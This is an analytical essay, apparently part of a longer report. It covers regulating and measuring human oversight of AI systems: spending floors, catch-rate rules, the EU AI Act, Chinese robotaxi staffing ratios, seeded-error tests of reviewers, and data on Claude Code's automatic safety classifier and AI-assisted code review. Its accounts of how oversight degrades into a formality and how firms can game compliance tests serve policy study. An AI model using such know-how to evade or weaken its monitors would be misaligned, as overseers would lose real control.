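Liability gives a firm little reason to oversee its machines if the firm has few assets or its victims never sue. Lawmakers can instead require oversight before any harm occurs. They can set a minimum amount of review, such as a number of staff per machine, or require reviewers to have certain training and recent practice. Or they can require a result, such as a minimum catch rate or a maximum residual error rate, and let the firm decide how to achieve it.

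The choice matters most when a firm gets a better model. The table applies several rules to the hypothetical firm, whose own losses are $10,000 per uncaught error. Each cell gives review spending per decision, with the residual error rate in brackets.

| Rule | 2% model | 0.2% model | 0.02% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.21 (0.02%) | $4.61 (0.02%) | $0 (0.02%) |
| Spend at least $9.21 per decision | $9.21 (0.02%) | $9.21 (0.002%) | $9.21 (0.0002%) |
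| Catch at least 90% of errors | $9.21 (0.02%) | $4.61 (0.02%) | $4.61 (0.002%) |
| Let through errors in at most 0.002% of decisions | $13.82 (0.002%) | $9.21 (0.002%) | $4.61 (0.002%) |

The spending floor stops the firm from cutting review at all, so every improvement in the model makes its decisions safer. A required catch rate lets the firm cut spending to the lowest amount that achieves that rate. Under a limit on residual errors, the firm saves $4.61 per decision each time its model becomes ten times better, but it can't let errors rise above the limit.

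Rules on training and practice affect how much reviewers catch per dollar, not the firm's total spending on review. A firm that had to employ excellent reviewers could still show them only one case in a thousand.

### What a spending floor costs

Suppose a regulator sets the floor at $9.21 per decision because that suits the 2% model, and the firm then switches to the 0.2% model. The floor lowers the residual error rate from 0.02% to 0.002%. Per decision, this costs the firm an extra $4.60 and prevents $1.80 of loss, so the floor is worthwhile only if the true harm from an error is more than about 2.6 times the loss the firm counts. With the 0.02% model, the harm would have to be more than about 4.7 times that loss.

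Even then, a lower floor might be better. If the true harm is 2.6 times what the firm counts, the best amount to spend on review is about $6.50. The $9.21 floor is optimal only if the true harm is ten times what the firm counts.

Uncertainty about the model strengthens the case for the floor. If the new model's true error rate were still 2%, the floor would prevent $18 of loss per decision instead of $1.80. If the chance of that were above about 17%, the floor would pay for itself even if errors did no harm to outsiders.

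A spending floor also gives the firm less reason to buy a better model. Without a floor, switching from the 0.2% model to the 0.02% model saves the firm $4.61 per decision, all of it in review costs. With the floor, the switch saves only 18 cents, so the firm would not pay an extra dollar per decision for the better model. If the rule instead limits residual errors, the firm can still save the full $4.61 by switching.

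### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies mainly on rules about design and competence. Its oversight requirements cover "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current text, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remember that people tend to rely too much on automated advice.

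The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Operators must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act set no general minimum for staff numbers, review time or the share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks", and Article 26 leaves the operator free to organize its own resources. A firm with a better model can therefore argue that it needs less review than before, although it must still assign a competent person to oversee the model.

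The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. An operator can't act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. If each catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%, but the second person adds nothing if both miss the same ones. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

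Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both without changing their wording. The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
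| Safety components of regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption could discourage improvements. If installing a better model counts as a significant change, a private operator can avoid the oversight rules for longer by keeping the old one.

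The Omnibus loosened other requirements too. The European Commission may now limit Article 14 for some products if other EU laws protect people at least as well. Under a separate duty that already applies, firms must take measures to support their staff's learning about the use of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of knowledge.

### China's ratio of operators to robotaxis

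China has used a much more specific rule for autonomous taxis. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let fully autonomous taxis run without a safety officer on board if the city government approves, but the company must then have at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Taxis with less advanced automation need an officer in each vehicle.

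The guidelines therefore let companies replace people with better technology, but only in one large step. A company that reaches full autonomy can cut its safety staff by two thirds, and further improvements don't let it cut more. If a remote officer costs $30 an hour, supervision costs $10 per vehicle-hour with one officer for every three vehicles, compared with $1.50 if one officer could watch 20. The guidelines also require companies to give officers more training whenever the driving software changes.

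An industry newsletter quoted by Human Progress reports that China has since loosened the ratio and that the robotaxi company Pony.ai had reached one remote operator per 20 vehicles by early 2025. The newsletter doesn't identify an official decision that changed the rule. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had found no final version of the guidelines by October 2025, so it's unclear how strictly the original ratio applied.

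A ratio of cars to remote operators that works on an ordinary day may be inadequate if many cars fail at once. On March 31, 2026, nearly 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stalled at the same time in Wuhan, according to Caixin Global (2026). If each stalled car took an operator ten minutes, an operator responsible for three would need half an hour to get them all moving, and one responsible for 20 would need more than three hours. Extra operators would help only if they could still communicate with the cars, which a system-wide failure might prevent.

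Three Chinese ministries ordered safety changes across the industry in April. China had suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months after the incidents, but resumed them by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

China is now adding a rule about results. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to ensure that autonomous systems are as safe as human drivers. The rules also require a way to override the system and, where a human serves as backup, monitoring of the driver's readiness to take over. Unlike the trial guidelines, this national standard is mandatory. It takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

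Matching human drivers is a clear goal but hard to verify. If human drivers had one serious crash per million kilometers, a new system would have to drive about three million kilometers without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A major software update could make that evidence outdated.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

US regulators require nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots to have recent practice, even if their employers would rather save the money. Gan and Gan describe the rules for licensed reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter to keep their active status. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they return. All licensed operators take an operating test every year and practice responding to specified emergencies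 and other abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

A similar rule could be affordable for the hypothetical firm. The firm has no reviewers when it uses the model with a 0.02% error rate, but if the rate jumped to 0.2%, it would need $46,000 of review a week, or about 23 full-time reviewers at $50 an hour. It could move 23 trained people to other jobs and bring each of them back for 56 hours of practice a quarter, which would cost about 50 cents per decision. A ready team was worth 77 cents per decision in the earlier example, where rebuilding one took 12 weeks, so the rule would be worth its cost. If the firm could rebuild the team in a week, the rule would cost far more than it saved.

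The type of practice matters as much as the amount. A pilot can satisfy a rule about takeoffs and landings without flying much by hand. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, government auditors reported that the agency lacked a system to ensure pilots kept their manual skills and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand.

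A person reviewing AI outputs could likewise spend 56 hours a quarter approving them with the AI's verdict on the screen and learn little about finding errors alone. A useful practice rule would require reviewers to judge some cases without AI help and test how well they did on those cases. The nuclear rules come closer to this than the landing requirement because they combine hours on the job with an annual test.

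### When a required reviewer becomes a formality

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people often can't do the checking the policies expect of them. It argues that the policies then make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to a person who was supposed to prevent mistakes. Blame can also shift from the agency and the vendor to the employee who approved the system's output.

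Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to prevent it. That illusion can leave people worse off than if the law had never allowed the system. Suppose a government approves the 2% model because it expects reviewers to catch 99% of errors, leaving 0.02% of decisions wrong. If reviewers catch only half, 1% of decisions are wrong, which is worse than if employees had made the decisions themselves and got 0.5% wrong.

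The firms that most need a minimum are also the most likely to treat it as a formality. A firm that bears only a tenth of each loss would do no review with the 0.2% model. If a rule makes it spend $9.21 per decision, careful reviewers would prevent $19.80 of harm, but the firm itself would save only $1.98. If keeping reviewers attentive costs more than $1.98 per decision on top of their basic pay, the firm does better to hire people who approve everything, which satisfies the rule but leaves the expected harm at $20 per decision.

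A firm that bears its full losses has a much stronger reason to make the required review effective. But it would have chosen a sensible amount of review without the rule, so the minimum mostly adds cost.

### Testing detection instead of presence

Regulators can test whether reviewers catch errors instead of checking that a reviewer is present. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests of compliance with the AI Act that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has training and a stop button, but only an experiment can show whether the reviewer notices when to press it.

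The right test of human oversight depends on the overseer's job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the two together outperform either alone. For a robotaxi operator, a regulator could measure how long the operator takes to bring a car to safety. For a claims reviewer, it could measure the share of deliberately planted errors the reviewer catches. To show that reviewers improve on the AI, it would also have to count the correct AI decisions they wrongly change.

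Testing the catch rate is much easier than measuring a very low error rate after review. The firm would need about 150,000 audited decisions without an error, or 15 weeks of its work, to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.002% of decisions are wrong after review. It would need about 300 seeded errors without a miss to show with the same confidence that reviewers catch at least 99% of errors.

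A regulator that required a 90% catch rate would also have to allow for luck. Suppose it seeds 100 errors and passes any firm that catches at least 85. A firm that catches 90% on average would pass 96% of the time, one that catches 80% would pass 13% of the time, and one that catches 75% would pass 1% of the time. If the regulator instead required 90 catches, a firm that exactly met the legal standard would fail more than 40% of the time.

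The regulator should run some tests without notice, because a firm that knows the date can assign its best reviewers or give them more time. Gan and Gan also recommend testing people both with and without their automated checker. The comparison can reveal reviewers who follow the checker when it is wrong and reviewers who can't manage without it. The AI Act requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how a firm should show that they would still be competent if the checker failed.

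Testing addresses Green's first criticism better than the second. Green wants agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit their plans to public review. Detection tests can provide some of that evidence, but they can't show whether an agency should use an algorithm at all for a purpose such as predicting who will commit a crime.

### Combining regulation with liability

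Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between safety rules and liability for harm. Liability has the advantage if firms understand their risks better than regulators do, and it tends to be cheaper to administer because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage if firms can't pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit.

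For AI oversight, these considerations conflict. A firm usually knows more than a regulator about its decisions and what a mistake would cost, which favors liability. But victims can't sue over errors they never discover, which favors regulation.

In a second 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. To see why in the running example, suppose all firms use the 0.2% model, but an error does $10,000 of harm at half of them and $100,000 at the other half. The regulator can't tell them apart, so it must set one spending floor for all. Under liability, firms expect to pay for half of the harm they cause. The last column averages the cost of review plus all harm, whoever bears it.

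| Policy | Review at low-stakes firms | Review at high-stakes firms | Average total cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of $8.01, no liability | $8.01 | $8.01 | $10.01 |
| Liability, no floor | $3.22 | $7.82 | $9.52 |
| Liability and a floor of $4.61 | $4.61 | $7.82 | $9.21 |
| Best possible | $4.61 | $9.21 | $8.91 |

Without liability, $8.01 is the best single floor, but it is too high for half the firms and too low for the rest. Liability makes high-stakes firms spend more than low-stakes ones, but both spend too little. Adding a modest floor to liability corrects the shortfall at the low-stakes firms without making them overspend.

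Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson reached a similar conclusion in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), starting from a different problem. Under negligence, firms that are unsure how much care a court will demand may take too little or too much. A regulatory minimum can correct for too little care. As in Shavell's model, the best minimum is lower than it would be without liability.

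They describe regulation and liability as complements because the two can work better together than liability does alone. "Complements" can also mean that strengthening one makes the other more valuable. In that sense, the floor and liability are substitutes in the example, because the floor saves less when firms expect to pay for more of the harm. A $4.61 floor saves an average of $6.70 per decision if firms expect to pay a tenth of the harm, 31 cents if they expect to pay half, and nothing if they expect to pay all of it. The best policy may still use both.

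The benefit of combining a floor with liability also depends on courts still holding firms liable when they meet the minimum. If courts treated the $4.61 floor as proof of reasonable care, high-stakes firms would cut their review spending from $7.82 to $4.61. The average total cost would rise to $15.61 per decision, compared with $9.52 under liability alone.

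## What staffing and usage records show so far

To find out whether firms spend less on checking better models, a researcher would need the model's error rate and the firm's spending on checks for the same work over several years. Records from audit firms, robotaxi companies and software developers cover staffing or how often staff step in, but almost never the model's error rate.

### Two studies of audit firms

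Two studies of American audit firms in the 2010s agree that AI improved audits but disagree about whether it reduced the number of auditors.

In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (2022), Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues searched more than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest audit firms for people who worked on AI. They compared firms by how much AI workers' share of staff had grown over three years. When that growth was one standard deviation higher, a firm's clients were 5.0% less likely to have to correct their published accounts. The firm also had 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1% fewer after four, with the cuts falling on junior staff.

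Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, identified AI workers in the same way but compared offices instead of firms. Auditor jobs rose 4.3% at offices that hired an AI employee, relative to offices that hadn't yet hired one. The gains were mainly at junior and middle levels.

| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | 36 firms | 648 offices of 163 firms |
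| Period | 2010–2019 | 2011–2019 |
| Measure of AI | Growth in AI workers' share of staff | Whether the office had hired an AI worker |
| Auditor jobs | 7.1% fewer after four years | 4.3% more |
| Junior jobs | 11.8% fewer after four years | More |
| Audit quality | 5.0% lower chance of a correction | More accurate opinions on clients' finances and controls |

Both results could be right if AI reduces staff across a firm while the offices that use it most win extra work. Suppose a firm has two offices with 1,000 auditors each, and headquarters gives both the same AI software. Only the first hires an AI specialist, and that office attracts new clients. If the first office ends up with 970 auditors and the second with 930, the firm has 5% fewer auditors than before, but the office with the specialist has 4.3% more than the other.

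Interviews with audit partners fit this explanation. In both studies, partners said that firms develop AI centrally, and several told Law and Shen that business growth had raised their headcount. Timing may also matter, because the cuts that Fedyk and colleagues found took three or four years to appear. For an office that hired its first AI worker in 2017, Law and Shen's data cover only the next two years.

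Law and Shen offer a more critical explanation. They argue that Fedyk and colleagues found slower growth in auditor jobs, not a decline. For example, a firm that increases its number of auditors by 2% instead of 10% has about 7% fewer than it would have had, but still more than it started with. Law and Shen also report that the earlier result may not hold unless the analysis controls for both firm size and Big 4 membership, which overlap heavily.

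Law and Shen's estimate has a weakness, because offices that hire AI specialists may already have been expanding. They try to rule this out by using the local supply of AI talent to predict which offices hire them. That works only if cities with more AI talent don't need more auditors for some other reason.

Neither study measures how accurate the AI was or how long auditors spent checking it. Auditors mainly check clients' accounts, and AI does part of that work, so a change in the number of auditors reflects both ordinary production and oversight. Savings on a single task can be large, as in a study cited by Law and Shen in which drones and counting software cut the time for an inventory count from 681 hours to 19. An office that saves that much labor and still hires auditors must be taking on more work or moving people to other tasks, so its hiring is weak evidence of how closely anyone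 checks the AI.

Both datasets end in 2019, before firms had today's language models, so the two studies are best read as history.

### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to help the cars in confusing situations, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a rare staffing figure. In February 2026, the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, compared with one for every three in China's 2023 guidelines.

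Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride. At an illustrative $30 an hour, remote assistance would cost 88 cents per ride. This is an estimate of oversight spending, e, for one company on one date. It excludes the other staff who support the cars, and there is no error rate in the figures to compare it with.

The best evidence about the trend comes from letters to Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies in February 2026 how often their vehicles needed help. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote on behalf of the self-driving truck company that the frequency "varies".

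Waymo's letter went a little further, stating that improvements to the driving system had "materially reduced" requests for help per mile, that the company expected this to continue, and that staffing levels would "change accordingly". This is the clearest statement in these records that a company intends to use less human help per mile as its system improves. But Waymo withheld the request rate and the ratio of assistants to vehicles as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much help a given improvement replaces.

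Even the request rate would be an imperfect measure of model quality. Waymo's assistants respond to requests but don't watch the cars, so they never see a mistake that the software makes with high confidence and without sending a request. Fewer requests could mean that the car makes fewer mistakes or that the threshold for sending a request has risen. Waymo also wrote that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers, so many requests come from situations that the car can handle without a person.

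Motional, another robotaxi company, disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. The cars improved at handling these obstacles relative to other tasks, but the change in share doesn't show whether the company needs fewer assistants. Suppose the cars made 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, 10 of them for other reasons. The total would have fallen to about 11 if those other requests stayed at 10, but it would not have changed if they rose to 94.

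Zoox's letter describes the reverse relationship, in which oversight limits how much the machine does. The company tracks how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if the staff are overstretched, whereas patent offices and courts can't reduce their workload this way.

Remote help can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one followed it. One incident can't show how often assistants make things worse.

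Waymo's safety record doesn't show how many remote assistants it needs. The company reported 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. That result combines the car's own driving with any help it received. Since Waymo says remote assistance isn't designed to prevent collisions in real time, the crash record probably reflects the car's driving more than the assistants' work.

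### Coding agents with fewer approvals and more interruptions

Software developers now supervise AI agents that write and run code. One of these agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' supervision changed as they gained experience.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% of turns for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

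Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since a new user who dislikes a step can refuse it at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. But the number of interruptions is a poor measure of errors caught. In a sample of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% applies to new and experienced users alike, new users interrupted to give context or corrections in 1.6% of turns and experienced users in 2.9%.

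So experienced users seem to oversee the agent differently. Whether they oversee it less depends on how closely they watch it between interruptions, which the data don't cover. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The comparison is also between users with different levels of experience and leaves out model quality, so it can't show that people supervise less because the agent has improved. The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, but the rise was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. This suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the product could all have contributed.

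Anthropic's figures for its own employees come closer to measuring both model quality and oversight. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, as expected if model quality and oversight are substitutes.

However, interventions fall when there are fewer errors to correct, even if people watch just as closely. If the success rate rose from 30% to 60%, failures would drop by 43%, so a 39% fall in interventions would be roughly what we would expect from equally attentive employees. If it rose from 10% to 20%, failures would drop by only 11%, and a 39% fall in interventions would probably mean that employees were correcting a smaller share of them. Anthropic reports that the success rate doubled but not what it was at the start. The success rate also covers only the hardest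 tasks, whereas the intervention figure covers all tasks.

The work also changed over a similar period. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated what freelancers would charge for the same tasks. The average session's estimated value rose by 27%. If the loss from an error rose in proportion, the agent's error rate would have had to fall by more than 21% to make another minute of checking less valuable. A task's price is only a rough guide to the harm a mistake could do, but the increase is a reason to doubt any calculation that assumes the loss from an error stays constant.

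More complex work can get less supervision. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabeled them as involving a person. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which could explain the gap even if customers made no judgment about risk.

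### Automatic checks in place of human approval

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval prompts with an automatic check as the default for many Claude Code users. A classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, now examines each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

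Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision with usage data. Users approved 97% of the prompts, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users seem to have saved their attention for the larger decisions.

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research vendor run a seeded-error test. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

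| Who checks | Dangerous commands blocked | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Automatic check | 937 of 1,053 | 89.0% |
| Both, if either can block | 943 of 1,053 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that the testers blocked only six commands that the automatic check allowed. Keeping human approval on top of the automatic check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of the 116 that got past the automatic check. Anyone who assumed that people catch the same share of errors with or without an automatic check would overestimate what people add to it by a factor of almost three.

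Testers also became less attentive with repetition. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's block rate stayed the same.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files might disappear. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. It reports supporting evidence from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or caution.

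Because the classifier works without a person, this change reduces human oversight and adds to model quality. Fewer errors can still get through, since the approval prompts caught so little. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and in those sessions the classifier would add a safeguard without replacing a human check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where a single missed error can be very expensive.

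### Code review after output doubled

The most detailed record of oversight comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

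| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many on average. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

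Whether human review rose or fell depends on the measure. The growth in volume and the shares in the table imply that the company's staff reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no other person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer who spent the same time on each one would have examined each line less closely.

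He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for their size. Those labeled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. The cutback in human review therefore fits a shortage of reviewers better than a belief that AI code needs less checking. The company kept up by letting more work bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

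Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers also weren't disproportionately likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. There are at least three possible explanations. The AI's code may have contained fewer errors, which would be a gain in model quality. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, which would mean software had replaced people. Or human review may never have caught many errors, which would mean the company had been paying for review that achieved little.

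Reversals are a crude measure of harm, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The number of reversals can also rise while their share stays stable. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reversals.

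The study measures human review well but not model quality. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and Anthropic released three stronger models during the study. The researchers tried to isolate each release's effect on output. When they repeated the analysis with a made-up release in August 2025, the estimated effect was just as large, so they could not separate the effect of better models from that of general growth in AI use.

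Public software projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organizations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a share that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

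The contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators" had far less human review. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, to below 30%. Comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate the effect of AI, because other people already reviewed less of their work.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid any human review of code. In the same study's survey, developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Teams that were already overwhelmed may have been the most likely to adopt it, so the survey doesn't show that AI review fails to save time. But it also doesn't support the hope that automated checking has already freed reviewers to look more closely at what remains.

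## What data would separate substitution from other causes

To find out whether better models cause firms to check less, a researcher would have to estimate how much the hours of human checking per decision change when the model's error rate changes but volume and stakes don't. With monthly records from many firms, this regression would give an estimate:

log h = β · log p + γ · log N + δ · log L + firm effect + month effect + unexplained variation

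Here h is the hours people spend checking per decision, and p, N and L are the error rate, volume and loss per uncaught error, as before. Because of the logarithms, β is roughly the percentage change in checking hours associated with a 1% change in the error rate. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as how cautious their managers are, and the month effect removes changes that affect every firm at once, such as a new law.

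A positive β means that firms check less as error rates fall, so they treat model quality and oversight as substitutes. A negative β means that they check more as models improve, as they would if the two were complements. If β is close to zero, firms don't adjust their checking to the error rate.

In the running example, if reviewers' pay stays constant, switching from the 2% model to the 0.2% model halves the hours of checking on the exponential curve, which gives a β of about 0.30. On the inverse-linear curve, β is about 0.62. Yet the firm with the larger β ends up safer, because its residual error rate falls by a factor of 3.2, while the other firm's doesn't change. A researcher therefore needs the catch rate as well as β to work out how much of a model's safety improvement a firm gives up.

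The other coefficients help explain why firms behave as they do. In the example, the best spending depends only on p times L, so β and δ should be equal. Firms that respond to error rates but ignore stakes aren't minimizing expected losses. The volume coefficient γ should be zero if firms can hire as many reviewers as they want, and −1 if the review team can't grow, because the same review hours must then cover more decisions.

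Someone other than the reviewers has to measure the error rate. Reviewers report fewer errors when they check less, which can make β look positive even though the model hasn't changed. Random noise in the error rate biases the estimate of β toward zero. If half of the variation in the log error rate is noise, the estimate will be about half the true value. Firms that stop checking altogether can't be included in a log regression, because zero has no logarithm. Dropping them would remove the clearest cases of substitution, so the researcher should use a method that accepts zeros, such as Poisson regression.

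### What headcount leaves out

Most public records give headcount, as in the studies of audit firms, and headcount can fall for many reasons besides a better model.

| Cause | What happens to headcount | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Lower volume | Falls, with no change in checking per decision | Hours per decision |
| Higher wages | Can fall even if the budget doesn't | Hours and hourly pay |
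| Outsourcing | Falls, though contractors do the same checking | Contractors' hours |
| Renamed jobs | Falls on paper only | Hours by task, not by job title |
| Automated checks replace people | Falls, though the main model hasn't changed | Error rates before and after the automated checks |
| People intervene instead of approving each action | Can fall or stay the same | Time spent watching, as well as approvals |

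Because automated checks count as model quality, p should be the error rate after those checks. A researcher who used the rate before the checks would see human oversight fall for no apparent reason.

Headcount can also rise while checking per decision falls. Suppose an insurer has 40 reviewers who check 52,000 claims a month and spend six minutes on each. The insurer then gets a better model, automates another 148,000 claims a month and hires 20 more reviewers who work the same hours. Headcount rises by half, but the average review time per claim falls to 2.3 minutes.

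Even that drop doesn't prove substitution. If the new claims are all small and get one minute each, reviewers still spend just over six minutes on each of the original claims. In that case, the average would have fallen because the insurer added claims with lower stakes, and a regression that omits L would wrongly attribute the drop to the better model.

A total can also hide a shortage of the people who matter most. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference where submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 32%. Submissions per area chair therefore rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

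### Upgrades that firms don't choose

A firm that wants to cut costs may buy a better model and dismiss reviewers in the same month, and a regression would then attribute the dismissals to the model, even though the firm had already planned them. A developer retiring an old model could avoid this problem by moving its customers to the replacement in waves, in random order. Customers still waiting for the upgrade would show what would have happened without it.

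If checking per decision falls by 40% at the upgraded firms and by 15% at those still waiting for the upgrade, the upgrade accounts for a drop of about 29%, since 0.60 divided by 0.85 is 0.71. If the upgrade also halved the error rate, then β, the elasticity of checking with respect to the error rate, is about 0.5. This comparison isn't possible when every customer gets the new model on the same day, because the month effect then absorbs the whole change. A similar problem arose in the study of the software company by He and colleagues, where a made-up release date appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

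Firms may respond to a better model by giving it more work and higher-stakes work, which complicates this design. To measure substitution on unchanged work, the researcher should follow the kinds of decisions that each firm had automated before the upgrade. A separate estimate should cover all of the firm's work and its total hours of checking, because the argument that better models lead to more oversight depends on growth in volume and stakes.

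Firms may also respond to a model's reputation instead of its accuracy. One test is to compare a release that makes the model faster but no more accurate with one that improves accuracy. If checking falls as much after the first as after the second, lower error rates aren't the reason. The developer could also tell a random half of its customers the new error rate, which would show whether better information changes how much they check.

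Such a study would have to run for years, because firms need time to learn how good a model is and to change their staffing. In one of the audit-firm studies, job cuts took three or four years to appear.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

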